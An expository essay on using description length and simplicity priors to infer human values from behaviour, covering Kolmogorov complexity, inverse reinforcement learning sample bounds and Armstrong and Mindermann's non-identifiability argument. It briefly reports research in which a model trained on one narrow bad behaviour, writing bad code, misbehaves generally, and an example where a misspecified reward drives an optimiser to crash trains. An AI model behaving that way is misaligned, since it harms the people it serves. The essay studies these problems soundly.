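A new clause is worth adding only if it accounts for enough cases. A 15-bit clause that covered two of the last six exceptions would save about 10 bits, which is less than its own length. A clause of the same length that covered three would save about 16 bits and be barely worth adding.

With only 20 choices, neither rule gives a shorter description than a plain list of the choices, although the person behaves in much the same way as before. The three descriptions are about equally long at around 60 choices, when the two rules, with 9 and 2 exceptions respectively, take about 60 and 62 bits and the plain list takes 60. With more data than that, the longer rule soon gives the shortest description.

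### From lengths to probabilities

A vocabulary of 1,024 English words is an arbitrary choice. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently proposed measuring length in a general-purpose programming language instead. The Kolmogorov complexity *K* of an object is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Grünwald compares three sequences of 10,000 bits. The first is 0001 repeated 2,500 times, which a one-line program can print. The second comes from tossing a fair coin, and the shortest program that prints it almost certainly has to contain the whole sequence. The third has about four times as many 0s as 1s but no other pattern, and can be compressed to roughly 7,200 bits.

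Solomonoff used program length to define a prior:

$$P(H) \propto 2^{-K(H)}$$

Each extra bit halves a hypothesis's weight, since 2^−(K+1) is half of 2^−K. Similarly, if a program were written by tossing a coin for each bit, each extra bit would halve the chance of getting that particular program. If we treat the lengths in the promise example as values of *K*, the harm clause adds 25 bits, so before seeing any data the learner gives the plain rule about 34 million times the weight of the longer one.

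Quinlan and Rivest show that choosing the shortest total description is then the same as choosing the most probable hypothesis. If the data have probability 2^−L(D|H) under the hypothesis, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(H \mid D) \propto 2^{-K(H)} \cdot 2^{-L(D \mid H)} = 2^{-\left[K(H) + L(D \mid H)\right]}$$

After 200 choices, the longer promise rule is ahead by 57 bits, which makes it more than 10¹⁷ times as probable as the plain rule, even though the prior strongly favoured the plain rule.

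Grünwald treats MDL as a strategy of choosing simple models when data are few. A strategy can be clever or stupid but not true or false, so in his view using MDL doesn't commit anyone to believing that the world is simple. In one of his examples, the true curve is an exponential, which no polynomial matches exactly. A learner that uses MDL to fit polynomials will choose higher degrees as data accumulate, and its predictions will get closer to the curve. Similarly, a learner that prefers short rules can still find, with more data, that someone's values are complicated.

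### Why prefer short rules?

The most practical reason is that a learner with no such preference will fit noise. For any *n* points with different *x*-values, some polynomial of degree at most *n* − 1 passes through all of them, but it usually predicts new points badly. The six extra clauses about promises are the same kind of mistake. Description length guards against it because random data almost never compress. Grünwald shows that if someone fixes a code in advance and then tosses a fair coin, the chance that the code shortens the results by more than *k* bits is below 2^−k. The better promise rule saves 111 bits, so the person was very unlikely to be deciding by coin toss.

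More computing power would not remove the need for a prior. Gilboa and Samuelson (2009), in *Preferring Simplicity*, imagine two commuters, Sally and Lisa, who check whether a bus runs in consecutive 12-hour periods and see the pattern 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, where 1 means the bus ran. Sally picks the simplest theory, that the bus runs every other period. Lisa considers all theories that fit equally good, and happens to pick the binary digits of 43/128, which predict that the bus will run in the next period and then not for the following five. Lisa may be able to think of every theory, but without a way to rank them she predicts no better than someone who can't think of any. Gilboa and Samuelson acknowledge that the ranking could also come from plausibility or social norms, so their argument shows that Lisa needs some prior, but not that it has to be based on length.

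Formal results give more specific guarantees. If a rule is wrong about more than a fraction ε of cases, the chance that it fits *m* randomly drawn cases perfectly is less than (1 − ε)^m. There are fewer than 2^(L+1) rules of at most *L* bits, so the chance that any such bad rule fits perfectly is less than

$$2^{L+1}(1-\varepsilon)^m$$

With 200 cases and rules of up to 45 bits, this gives 95% confidence that a rule that fits all of the cases is wrong about at most 16% of new cases drawn in the same way. With 20 cases, that limit rises above 80%.

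This calculation depends on how many rules the learner considers, not on whether they are simple. The philosopher Daniel Herrmann therefore argued in 2020 that a learner limited to the same number of very complex rules would do just as well. Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025), in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, reply that there may be no "most complex" rules to choose, because descriptions can always get longer. A set of candidate rules is also useless if it leaves out the right one. Length has a natural minimum, so a learner can start with the shortest rules and allow longer ones until it finds one that fits. But they agree with Herrmann that this is a practical advantage and not evidence that simple rules are more likely to be right. No learner does better than guessing when its results are averaged over every pattern the data could have.

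Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, discusses a guarantee for learners that combine hypotheses instead of choosing one. Such a learner gives each hypothesis *i* a weight *w(i)* and predicts with the weighted average. The probability it assigns to the data is then at least *w(i)* times the probability that hypothesis *i* assigns. Taking logarithms,

$$\text{loss of the learner} \le \text{loss of hypothesis } i - \log_2 w(i)$$

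where the loss is the total number of bits needed to encode what happens using the predictions. If *w(i)* is 2^−K(i), the learner does at most *K(i)* bits worse than hypothesis *i*, however long the sequence. Someone who had known the 45-bit promise rule from the start could never get more than 45 bits ahead.

Sterkenburg points out that this holds for any positive weights, so it is not clear what simplicity contributes. I think length still has a modest role here, largely for the reason Keinath-Esmail and Louis give.

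The weights can add up to at most one, and only finitely many hypotheses are shorter than any given length, so sufficiently long hypotheses must each get very little weight, however the weights are chosen.

*A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that a very simple solution to a problem people have failed to solve for decades probably relies on superficial features that will not hold elsewhere. If the harmless promises in the example were all in writing, "keep written promises" would fit as well as the rule about harm, and in fewer words.

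### Lengths that nobody can compute, in a language somebody has to choose

No program can compute *K* for every object. If one could, a short program could go through all possible sequences in order and print the first whose complexity was above a million bits. That program would describe the sequence in far fewer than a million bits, which is a contradiction. Finding a program that produces an object shows that *K* is at most that program's length, but there is no general way to rule out a shorter one.

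Practical versions of MDL therefore use a more limited language. Quinlan and Rivest used decision trees, which sort cases through a series of questions. The length of any given tree is easy to compute, but there are far too many trees to check them all, so a common approach is to grow a large tree and prune it. Sterkenburg describes an argument, going back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, that any method limited enough to be computable will fail to learn some computable pattern. For any such method, one can compute a sequence that it fails to learn, by always choosing a next outcome to which the method gave a probability of at most one half.

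The choice of language matters too. The invariance theorem says that for any two general-purpose programming languages A and B there is a constant *c* such that, for every object *x*,

$$\left|K_A(x) - K_B(x)\right| \le c$$

This is because a program in one language can begin with an interpreter for the other, whose length is the same whatever program follows. This fixed length hardly matters for very long data, but even a compact interpreter can take hundreds of bits, and only 57 bits separate the two promise rules. If the language had no short way to express harm, and the clause about it took 85 bits instead of 25, the longer rule would total about 149 bits and the plain rule would have the shorter total. Sterkenburg adds that if one picks two languages after choosing a particular sequence, the difference between the sequence's complexities in them can be "literally anything".

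Grünwald answers that MDL restricts which codes can be used. A refined version scores a whole family of hypotheses by how well its best member fits, plus a penalty for how many different data patterns the family could fit. This penalty does not depend on how the hypotheses are written down. He gives an example from research on how bright a light of a given intensity seems to people. Two standard models each have two adjustable numbers, but one is more flexible. When researchers generated small samples from the less flexible model, the more flexible one fitted better 67% of the time. Refined MDL corrects for this. But its simple form covers only a finite number of families that meet certain mathematical conditions, and somebody still has to decide which families to compare, with no agreed list for a learner that is looking for human values.

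### What minds find simple

A short rule can still be hard for a person to learn or use. *In defense of epicycles* (Endress, 2023) argues that formal complexity is generally unrelated to what people find easy. People notice that a figure is symmetric more readily than they notice that it consists of two copies of one shape, although symmetry requires the extra step of reversing one copy. Animals easily learn to associate a taste with sickness or a sound with pain, but have great difficulty associating a taste with pain, which is formally the same task.

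Seven-month-old babies can pick out the repetition pattern in syllables such as "ledidi" and recognise it in new ones. Yet adults who heard word triplets in patterns such as noun-noun-verb could not learn the equivalent rule, although they recognised the word classes and could learn other sequences of them. Endress concludes that a useful measure of complexity has to start from the operations that learners actually have.

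This is a serious problem for a value learner, because its data come from minds like these. People may not follow a rule that takes 20 bits in a programming language, and the rule they do follow may be long when written in that language. One could instead choose a language in which operations that are easy for people have short descriptions, and let the same operation have different lengths in different domains if necessary. That would answer much of Endress's objection, but the lengths would then depend on psychological research, and errors in that research would affect which rules the learner inferred.

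### Neural networks' own preference for simple functions

Most current learning systems are neural networks, which seem to have a built-in preference for simple functions even though nobody gives them explicit description lengths. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, report that this preference exactly offsets the exponential growth in the number of functions as complexity increases.

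*Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, a 2023 preprint of the work, describes experiments on functions that give a yes or no for each of 128 possible inputs. There are about 3 × 10³⁸ such functions. The researchers set a network's weights at random 100 million times and recorded which function it computed each time. The probability of a function fell roughly as 2^−K, with *K* estimated by a standard compression method. They then weakened this preference for simple functions by drawing the weights from a wider range, and trained networks of both kinds on 64 of the inputs. On the other 64, the networks with the weaker preference did much worse when the target function was simple. Both kinds did badly when it was very complex. A learner that picked at random among all functions that fitted the training data did no better than chance.

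Training can add a further push towards simplicity. Engineers commonly use weight decay, which shrinks a network's weights a little at each step. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proves that for networks that apply the same layers repeatedly and store their weights at a fixed precision δ, the smallest weights θ that can compute a function *f* satisfy

$$\min_{\theta} \frac{\lVert\theta\rVert_p^p}{\delta^p} \sim \frac{K(f)}{\log_2 K(f)}$$

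as *K(f)* grows. The left side measures the total size of the weights in units of δ. The logarithm appears because the position of each non-zero weight also carries information. It follows that the best possible solution under suitably tuned weight decay compresses the data about as well as the best hypothesis under the 2^−K prior. Actual training may not find that solution, and Musat found that the match does not easily extend from the best solution to a prior over all weights.

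The two-part code is awkward for networks, because the sender has to decide how precisely to write down each weight. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) instead encodes each block of data using a network trained only on the earlier blocks, much as Rissanen counts exceptions. It then subtracts the number of bits the fully trained network would need to encode the same data. The difference is roughly the number of bits needed to describe what the network learned. On two standard collections of small photographs, the correlation between this difference and the network's generalisation error was above 0.9.

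Sterkenburg doubts that such findings show that networks approximate Solomonoff's ideal. Any predictor favours whatever is short in some code, so after finding that networks favour what one popular compression method makes short, researchers still have to find out which kinds of data that preference suits. These experiments used photographs and yes-or-no functions, so we can't tell from them whether the preference suits human choices.

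### Rules that predict and rules about wants

Even the right rule for predicting someone's choices may not describe what they want. Rissanen treats noise as the bits that remain once the model is given. One of the six remaining broken promises might be a mistake, such as a forgotten appointment, and another might express a value, such as protecting a friend's secret, but each adds about five bits to the description.

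Regular mistakes can also become part of the rule. The commuter from the earlier example misses her exit when she is tired. Over enough trips, adding the rule "drives past the exit when tired" will shorten the description of her driving, and a learner that treated every rule as a preference would infer that she prefers the longer route when she is tired. The promise rule is similarly ambiguous, because it predicts the same choices whether the person cares about others, fears blame or is following a habit from childhood. A learner could try to settle this by also scoring the length of each proposed motive, but simplicity alone does not determine the reward function.

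## How long the rules may be and how much behaviour would be needed

The better rule about promises took 45 bits. A full account of what a person cares about would take far more, but nobody knows how many. The number matters because a longer account takes more behaviour to learn.

### The complexity-of-value thesis

Yudkowsky has long argued that human values take many bits to describe. In the early essay *Fake Utility Functions*, he wrote that people should no more expect to compress human morality into a simple utility function than to compress a large computer file into 10 bits. Arbital states the thesis in terms of Kolmogorov complexity. It holds that any goal short enough to write on a page of code would lead an AI to do badly by human standards, because human values contain many independent facts that no simple rule generates. On this view, Jeremy Bentham's attempt to reduce all value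 to pleasure failed, and later attempts at similar reductions will too.

Arbital supports this by pointing out that random data almost never compress. But evolution and learning did not produce human values at random. English text isn't random either, and ordinary software compresses it to less than half its length. The argument is a good reason to distrust any particular one-line theory of value, but it doesn't show how long the right description is.

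A related claim is that value is fragile. Arbital gives the example of an exact 1,000-byte specification of worthwhile happiness, and suggests that an AI with only 950 of those bytes might achieve none of the value rather than 95% of it, for example if the missing bytes required somebody conscious to experience the happy life. The LessWrong wiki compares this to dialling a ten-digit phone number with one wrong digit, which doesn't connect you to someone 90% similar to your friend. These numbers are only illustrations, and some omissions would surely be harmless.

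The thesis is about an AI whose programmers write its goals in full, so it supports learning values from people. Taken literally, it might be false, because Arbital acknowledges that a very short program might find human-like values by simulating the evolution of a hundred billion intelligent species and picking one that resembles humanity. Identifying one species among that many takes only about 37 bits. But the program would need an enormous amount of computing power and would create and destroy all those species, so Arbital restricts the thesis to methods that are feasible and acceptable.

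### Estimates from the genome

Arguments for a smaller number often start with the genome. It has about 3 billion letters, each one of four kinds, so it holds roughly 6 billion bits, or less than a gigabyte. Most of that has nothing to do with values, since the same genes also build livers and bones. Steven Byrnes, who distinguishes an innate part of the brain from a part that learns from scratch, has estimated that the innate part would take thousands of lines of pseudocode. If that means 5,000 lines of 50 characters, the total is 2 million bits, about a three-thousandth of the genome.

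But these figures limit only what people are born with. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* points out that what a mind learns depends on its experience as well as its reward function, and a person's experience has a very long description. The genome therefore doesn't limit how long a description of an adult's values can be. The commenter doubts that human values are particularly simple, but notes that they cannot be so big that they use up all of a brain's spare capacity.

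A separate question is how much of this a programmer would have to write down. In an online exchange in 2010, one commenter suggested that a drive to have grandchildren roughly captures human values, and that nobody cares much about details such as whether Jim prefers strawberry jam to raspberry. A critic replied that a good approximation should come within about 10 bits of the full description, while the grandchildren rule might fall 500 bits short. Being 10 bits short leaves 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally likely candidates, while being 500 bits short leaves more than 10¹⁵⁰. The 500 was a guess, but the critic also objected that species reproduce in very different ways, and that intelligent descendants of each could share the drive for grandchildren while valuing quite different things.

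The first commenter answered that most of the missing information is already in the environment, so a machine in our world needs only a pointer to the right planet, place and time, not a description of the world. The critic thought this made a second person's values easy to describe once the first person's had been described, but didn't make the first person's values any easier to describe.

I think they were talking about different lengths. Let *V* be a person's values and *W* everything a machine could find out about the world. Apart from a small overhead,

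$$K(V) \le K(W) + K(V \mid W)$$

where *K(V|W)* is the length of the shortest program that outputs *V* when given *W*. The critic was right that *K(V)* may be large. The first commenter was right that programmers only have to supply *K(V|W)*, which may be much smaller. Another comment in the exchange took this to its conclusion and proposed a fixed method of learning by example, with all the rest coming from the environment. That is the inductive proposal, and it still needs the rule for extracting values from people that Yudkowsky said nobody had found.

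Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) measured lengths of the second kind for ordinary language tasks in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*. They looked for the shortest program that reaches a given score when it can use a trained language model. The program may contain a prompt, compressed training examples or changes to the model, but the model itself doesn't count towards the length. On school mathematics problems, the tested models initially scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. A program of 4,358 bits, about as long as 90 words of plain text, raised the largest model's score to 72.2%. The best results at following instructions took slightly more than 10 million bits. One smaller model needed about 50 billion bits to reach its best score in mathematics.

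These are only upper limits. The tasks are also easier to specify than human values, and 72% would be a poor score if values are as fragile as Arbital suggests. But the experiment shows how short an instruction can be when the system receiving it has already learned a lot.

### From bits to demonstrations

The previous section's counting argument about short rules also gives a rough estimate of how much data would be enough to learn a longer description. Suppose a learner considers every description of up to 8,000 bits, the length of Arbital's imagined specification, and finds one that fits all the cases it has seen. About 53,000 cases are enough for 95% confidence that this description is wrong about at most 10% of similar new cases. For descriptions of up to 6 billion bits, about 40 billion cases are enough.

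*Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* gives a related guarantee for a learner that sees good answers but no rewards. The number of demonstrations needed grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate reward models. *L* bits can distinguish 2^*L* candidates, so the number needed grows in proportion to *L*.

However, more cases of the same kind don't help with a distinction that never comes up in them, such as the one between happy people and the animatronic figures in Soares's example. The concern raised on Arbital is that 50 of the 1,000 bytes might concern distinctions like this one.

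### The bottleneck argument

*Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* measures the size of values in dimensions instead of bits. It argues that evolution squeezed human motivation through a few narrow channels in the brain, so that small genetic changes could make local changes to behaviour. On this account, people's values are inconsistent because the compression lost information. The post suggests that the bottleneck is good news for value learning, because a machine could learn a reward with a few dimensions but would need an unreasonable number of examples to learn one with a thousand.

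The calculation behind this comes from Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They assume that the reward in each state is a weighted sum of *k* known features. For a driver, these might include the lane the car is in and whether it has just hit another car. The learner knows the features but not the weights. It works as follows:

1. Add up each feature over each demonstration, counting later steps for less, and average the totals across demonstrations.
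2. Find the weights under which the demonstrator does better, by the widest margin, than every policy found so far.
3. Compute the best policy for those weights and add it to the collection.
4. Repeat until the margin is small. Some mixture of the collected policies then has nearly the same feature totals as the demonstrator, and so earns nearly the same reward, whatever the true weights are.

Abbeel and Ng prove that this works if the number of demonstrations *m* satisfies

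$$m \ge \frac{2k}{(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\,\log\frac{2k}{\delta}$$

Here γ is the discount factor (β in the first section's formula), and 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of steps that matter. ε is how far the learner's expected total reward may fall short of the demonstrator's, δ is the probability that the guarantee fails, and the logarithm is natural.

The post sets ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. With γ = 0.99, or a horizon of about 100 steps, 1,000 features give

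$$m \ge \frac{2000}{(0.001)^2} \times \log 40{,}000 \approx 21 \text{ billion}$$

and 10 features give about 120 million, which is 177 times fewer. The post rounds this to a factor of about 200 and concludes that if learning complex values takes at least 20 billion samples, "we are doomed".

That conclusion doesn't follow from the formula, which gives a number of demonstrations that is enough but may not be necessary. In Abbeel and Ng's own experiments, far fewer were enough. In one, an agent moved around a grid with 64 features and γ = 0.99. With ε = 0.1, the formula gives about a billion demonstrations, but the learner came close to the expert's performance after a few. In another, the learner imitated five driving styles, including one that deliberately hit other cars, after watching two minutes of each.

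The tolerance ε is an absolute amount of reward. With γ = 0.99 the total reward can reach 100, so ε = 0.1 is a tolerance of 0.1% of the maximum, not 10% as the post describes it. A tolerance of 10% would be ε = 10, which would cut the number of demonstrations needed by a factor of 10,000.

The dependence on *k* is mostly an artefact as well. In 2007, Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, proved a similar guarantee for a different algorithm:

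$$m \ge \frac{2}{(\varepsilon'(1-\gamma))^2}\,\log\frac{2k}{\delta}$$

where ε′ is a third of ε if the learner makes no other errors. The factor *k* in front has gone. Abbeel and Ng had required the combined error across all the features to be small. But the sizes of the weights add up to at most 1, so it is enough for the error in each feature to be small. Syed and Schapire believe that their improvement applies to Abbeel and Ng's algorithm too.

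| Demonstrations that are enough (δ = 0.05) | 10 features | 1,000 features |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Abbeel and Ng, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 | 1.2 million | 212 million |
| Abbeel and Ng, γ = 0.99, ε = 0.1 | 120 million | 21 billion |
| Abbeel and Ng, γ = 0.99, ε = 10 | 12,000 | 2.1 million |
| Syed and Schapire, γ = 0.99, ε = 0.1 | 108 million | 191 million |
| Syed and Schapire, γ = 0.99, ε = 10 | 11,000 | 19,000 |

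With the better formula, going from 10 features to 1,000 less than doubles the number of demonstrations needed. So the argument does not show that values must have few dimensions for a machine to learn them.

The assumptions raise more serious difficulties. Both formulas require someone to supply the features, so to learn the rule about promises, a machine would already need a way to tell whether someone would be hurt. Abbeel and Ng list the automatic construction of features as an open problem. Their guarantee also covers only how well the learner performs, and they warn that it may never recover the true reward. The learner therefore needs a competent demonstrator. Syed and Schapire observe that a learner that matches its demonstrator performs almost as well or as badly as the demonstrator does, so one that learned from the commuter would also miss exits.

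### How many dimensions preferences have

The post may be right that human preferences have few dimensions, whether or not learning requires it. Some of the evidence it cites comes from Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*. They used 550,000 pairs of chatbot responses, each labelled with the better response. A language model represents each response as a list of numbers, 2,048 in a smaller model and 4,096 in a larger one. For each pair, they subtracted the rejected response's list from the preferred response's list. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which these differences vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on. Each direction can serve as a simple scoring rule for new responses.

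The first direction alone predicted preferences on a standard test about as well as a scoring rule trained on the same data (73.5% against 73.3% in the smaller model). Other directions did best on particular qualities, such as humour or storytelling. Most of the high-performing directions in the first 100 were among the first 40, and using more than 100 brought little gain.

Luo and colleagues also combined 100 directions to suit each taste, using five examples per taste. In the smaller model, average accuracy rose from 71.4% to 90.0%. But 100 random directions, combined in the same way, reached 84.8%, so about 70% of the improvement did not depend on finding the principal components. In the larger model, random directions accounted for about a third of the improvement. Also, GPT models, not people, supplied some of the labels.

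Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, using features that people can read, such as "uses emojis" or "refuses user's request". They extracted 32 features from each of seven collections of preference data, with about four active in a typical pair of responses. On average, these features achieved 67% of a full reward model's improvement over guessing.

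Such data can only reveal preferences about things on which the responses differ. Movva and colleagues compared two collections whose creators had given people the same instructions, to start conversations about values. In one, the responses came from 21 language models and differed mainly in style, tone and whether they answered at all. In the other, a single model wrote four responses meant to express diverse values, and these differed more in content. The number of dimensions researchers find therefore depends partly on the responses people were shown. We also don't know what the unexplained third contains, and if values are fragile, some of it could be important.

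### Why few dimensions can still need a long description

Even if a handful of dimensions captured everything, the description of each could be very long. A commenter on the bottleneck post cited experiments in which training a model on one narrow bad behaviour, such as writing bad code, makes it behave badly in general. One or a few directions inside the model often control this, which might suggest that its concept of goodness is simple. Another commenter replied that the model probably also has only one or a few directions for "elephant", but nobody could explain elephants to an alien by sending it a single number. The direction works only because the rest of the network already contains the concept.

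The first commenter largely accepted this and suggested an upper limit instead. A model with 8 billion parameters represents goodness fairly well and fits in 8 gigabytes, along with everything else it has learned. That is 64 billion bits, about ten times the size of the genome. The share that concerns goodness is presumably much smaller, but the commenter knew of no measurement of it.

The same distinction applies to the amount of data needed. Luo and colleagues needed only five examples of each taste because their models had already learned from vast amounts of text what humour and scientific rigour look like. A learner without those concepts would have to learn them first, and the formulas for *m* leave out the data needed for that.

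## Why the shortest explanation of behaviour leaves the values open

Suppose a learner had all the data and concepts it needed, and could predict what the commuter would do at every junction, whatever the weather and however tired she was. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that this learner still could not tell what she wants, and that preferring short explanations would not help. Their paper, presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2018, is the most direct objection to inferring values by simplicity. They proved part of their argument, but the rest is a conjecture that people still dispute.

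### One policy, two unknowns

Armstrong and Mindermann split a person into two parts. One is a reward function *R*, whose values lie between −1 and 1. The other is the *planner* *p*, the process, with all its biases, that turns a reward function into a policy. A *planner-reward pair* is one proposed split of a policy into how the agent decides and what it wants. It fits a policy π if

$$p(R) = \pi$$

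Most people would accept a split in which the commuter's reward function favours getting home soon and avoiding the steep road, and her planner usually finds the best route but makes her drive past the exit when she is tired.

The equation has two unknowns, the planner and the reward function, and the learner knows only the policy π. A reward function that gives a point for every minute behind a lorry fits the commuter's policy perfectly if the planner ignores the reward function and always outputs that policy. On this account, she wants to be behind lorries, but her choices don't depend on what she wants. The same construction works for every policy and every reward function, which is the whole proof of the paper's first theorem.

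Inverse reinforcement learning has other known ambiguities, but they are milder. Doubling every reward changes the numbers without changing what the agent prefers. If an agent decides perfectly, an observer can often separate competing explanations by watching it in many different environments. This doesn't work when the agent may be irrational in unknown ways, because the policy being explained already specifies what the agent does in every environment.

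Economists face the same problem with beliefs. Rawat and Rust explain that behaviour alone does not determine how much people discount the future, what they want and what they expect to happen. With 100 states and four actions, a policy contains 300 free numbers (three probabilities per state, since the fourth follows from the others), while the reward function alone contains 400. Researchers can make progress by assuming one unknown to infer another. For instance, one group inferred what professional tennis players believe about their serves by assuming that a server wants to win the game.

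### How much a wrong guess could cost

The *regret* of a machine's policy is the difference between the total reward it earns and the most it could have earned. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, proved a bound on regret for machines whose reward signal may be wrong, such as a cleaning robot whose sensor short-circuits in the shower and registers the maximum reward. Armstrong and Mindermann apply the bound to a machine that knows a person's policy but cannot rule out any reward function. With rewards between −1 and 1, the proof goes like this:

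1. Choose the reward function *R* for which the best and worst policies differ most. Call their totals *M* and *m*.
2. Suppose the machine's policy earns *G* under *R*. Its regret is *M* − *G*.
3. If the true reward function is −*R*, every total changes sign. The best policy now earns −*m* and the machine earns −*G*, so its regret is *G* − *m*.
4. The two regrets add up to *M* − *m*, so at least one of them is half of that or more.

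Since *M* − *m* is the largest regret possible,

$$\max_{R}\, \text{Reg}(\pi, R) \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\, \max_{\pi',\,R}\, \text{Reg}(\pi', R)$$

If total reward ranges from −10 to 10, a machine that gets the full 10 under *R* gets −10 if the true reward is −*R*, which is 20 less than the best possible total. A machine that hedges by getting zero under both falls 10 short whichever is true.

A reward function that is wrong about a single outcome can do damage. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, which treats Armstrong and Mindermann's result as established. In the example, a machine controls two railway switches. Its reward function matches people's values for three of the four settings but gives the highest value to the fourth, in which two trains collide, so a strong enough optimiser will cause the collision.

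*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that a bias can be undetectable from behaviour even in a very simple setting. In it, a person learns by experience which of several options succeeds most often, but sometimes misperceives the outcome. If she sees every success correctly but mistakes half of the failures for successes, an option that succeeds 40% of the time seems to her to succeed 70% of the time. She then acts exactly like an unbiased person whose option really succeeds 70% of the time, so an observer who sees only actions can only guess which of the two she is.

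Biechy and colleagues also found a way to detect confirmation bias, in which people discount evidence against what they already believe. The observer makes an option fail repeatedly and sees whether the person abandons it, as an unbiased person would, or keeps choosing it. But the test works because the observer already has a model of how each kind of person learns. In Armstrong and Mindermann's setting, the person's reaction to any test like this is already part of the policy, and every reward function still fits that policy.

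### Three short explanations with the wrong values

The usual response to results like these is to use a prior that favours simple hypotheses. If the hypothesis that the agent loves lorries but never finds them were much longer than the sensible one, a learner using the 2^−K prior would reject it. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore construct pairs of planners and reward functions that are short as well as wrong. They call these pairs degenerate because each reproduces the behaviour but attributes all of it to either the planner or the reward function.

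| Planner | Reward function | What it would mean for the commuter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Indifferent: outputs her policy whatever the reward | 0 for everything | She wants nothing and drives by rote |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for what her policy does, 0 for anything else | She wants to do exactly what she does, missed exits included |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for what her policy does, 0 for anything else | She hates everything she does and always does what she hates most |

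Under the zero reward, a machine that drove for her would have no reason to prefer one route over another. Under the second reward function, it would copy her, including her missed exits. Under the third, it would do anything except what she would do.

Each pair is only slightly longer than the policy. Start with the shortest program that generates π. To get the indifferent planner, add an instruction to ignore the input. To get the reward function in the second row, add an instruction to run the program and return 1 if its output matches the action in question, and 0 otherwise. The greedy planner is a short loop that tries each action and remembers the best. The third row needs two minus signs as well. So for the indifferent planner *p*_π, and similarly for the others,

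$$K(p_\pi, 0) \le K(\pi) + a$$

where *a* is the length of the added instructions. In the other direction, anyone who has a fitting pair can generate the policy by running the planner on the reward function, which takes another few instructions of length *b*:

$$K(\pi) \le K(p, R) + b$$

Together these give *K*(*p*_π, 0) ≤ *K*(*p*, *R*) + *a* + *b* for every fitting pair, including the sensible one. No explanation of the commuter's behaviour can therefore be more than *a* + *b* bits shorter than the one in which she wants nothing. These constants do not depend on how complicated she is, but they do depend on the language. Someone could design a language in which the sensible pair is a single symbol and every other pair is very long. The result holds for languages in which operations such as "ignore the input" and "find the largest" are short.

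A similar trick reverses any pair. Define −*p* as the planner that does with a reward function what *p* would do with its negative. Then

$$(-p)(-R) = p(-(-R)) = p(R) = \pi$$

If the sensible pair fits the commuter, so does a pair in which she wants to get home late by the steepest road and reliably chooses almost the worst way of doing it. The two pairs differ by two minus signs, and it isn't obvious which would be shorter. Engineers often write goals as penalties to minimise, and a program that stores penalties and minimises them is about as long as one that stores rewards and maximises them. If a brain worked with penalties, a machine that interpreted the stored numbers as rewards would get all of the person's wants backwards.

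### Charging for computing time

Some of these pairs are short but slow. To choose among eight actions, the greedy planner has to evaluate the reward eight times, and each evaluation runs the whole policy. Perhaps a prior that also counts running time would rule it out. One such measure, which Leonid Levin introduced, is

$$Kt(p,R) = \min\,\left[\,\text{length of } p + \text{length of } R + \log(\text{running time})\,\right]$$

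where the minimum is over programs for the planner and the reward function. Running the policy eight times instead of once adds only about 3 bits, since log₂ 8 = 3. A harsher measure adds the running time itself instead of its logarithm, so there the penalty could be large.

Armstrong and Mindermann answer in an appendix that neither measure affects the indifferent planner, which runs the policy just once. The other two planners can be nearly as fast if they may read the reward function's source code. They check whether the code has the form "return 1 if this policy would do that" and, if so, run the policy once and copy its answer.

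Limiting the length of the reward function alone, or of the planner alone, as people have also suggested, would not solve the problem, because a zero reward is as short as a reward function can be and a greedy planner is about as short as a planner can be. Requiring the two to have similar lengths would exclude all three pairs in the table. But a learner could still divide all situations into two groups by some simple rule and use the indifferent planner in one group and the greedy planner in the other, which would let it split the length between the reward function and the planner as required.

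### What they proved and what they conjecture

The theorems show that the degenerate pairs are close to the minimum length, but not that the sensible pair is far above it. If the sensible pair were the shortest of all, a learner that chose the shortest pair would find it. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore also need their Conjecture 9, that any pair people would call reasonable is well above the minimum. They give three arguments for it.

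The first is that biases are complicated. In one experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for various goods. A sensible pair has to specify how strong this effect is for each good, such as chocolate or wine, and for the particular person. Degenerate pairs contain no such detail, because the person never makes a mistake in the first two and makes the same mistake at every step in the third.

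They also argue that judgements about what counts as a mistake depend on who is judging. Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour differently. People disagree about which choices are rational in the Allais paradox, a set of gambles in which common choices conflict with the standard theory, and some change their minds after hearing an argument. A sensible pair would therefore contain information about the person doing the splitting as well as the person under study. Finally, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to infer what people want from their behaviour, without finding one.

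*Preferences and biases, the information argument* condenses the case into one claim, that people's preferences and biases together contain more information than their full policy. Let *B* be a list of how much the person loses through her mistakes in each situation. A sensible pair is enough to calculate both π and *B*, so, roughly,

$$K(p, R) \ge K(\pi, B) \approx K(\pi) + K(B \mid \pi)$$

The last term is the number of extra bits needed to specify her mistakes once her behaviour is known. Nobody has measured it, but if it is large, the sensible pair is longer than the degenerate ones by about that many bits.

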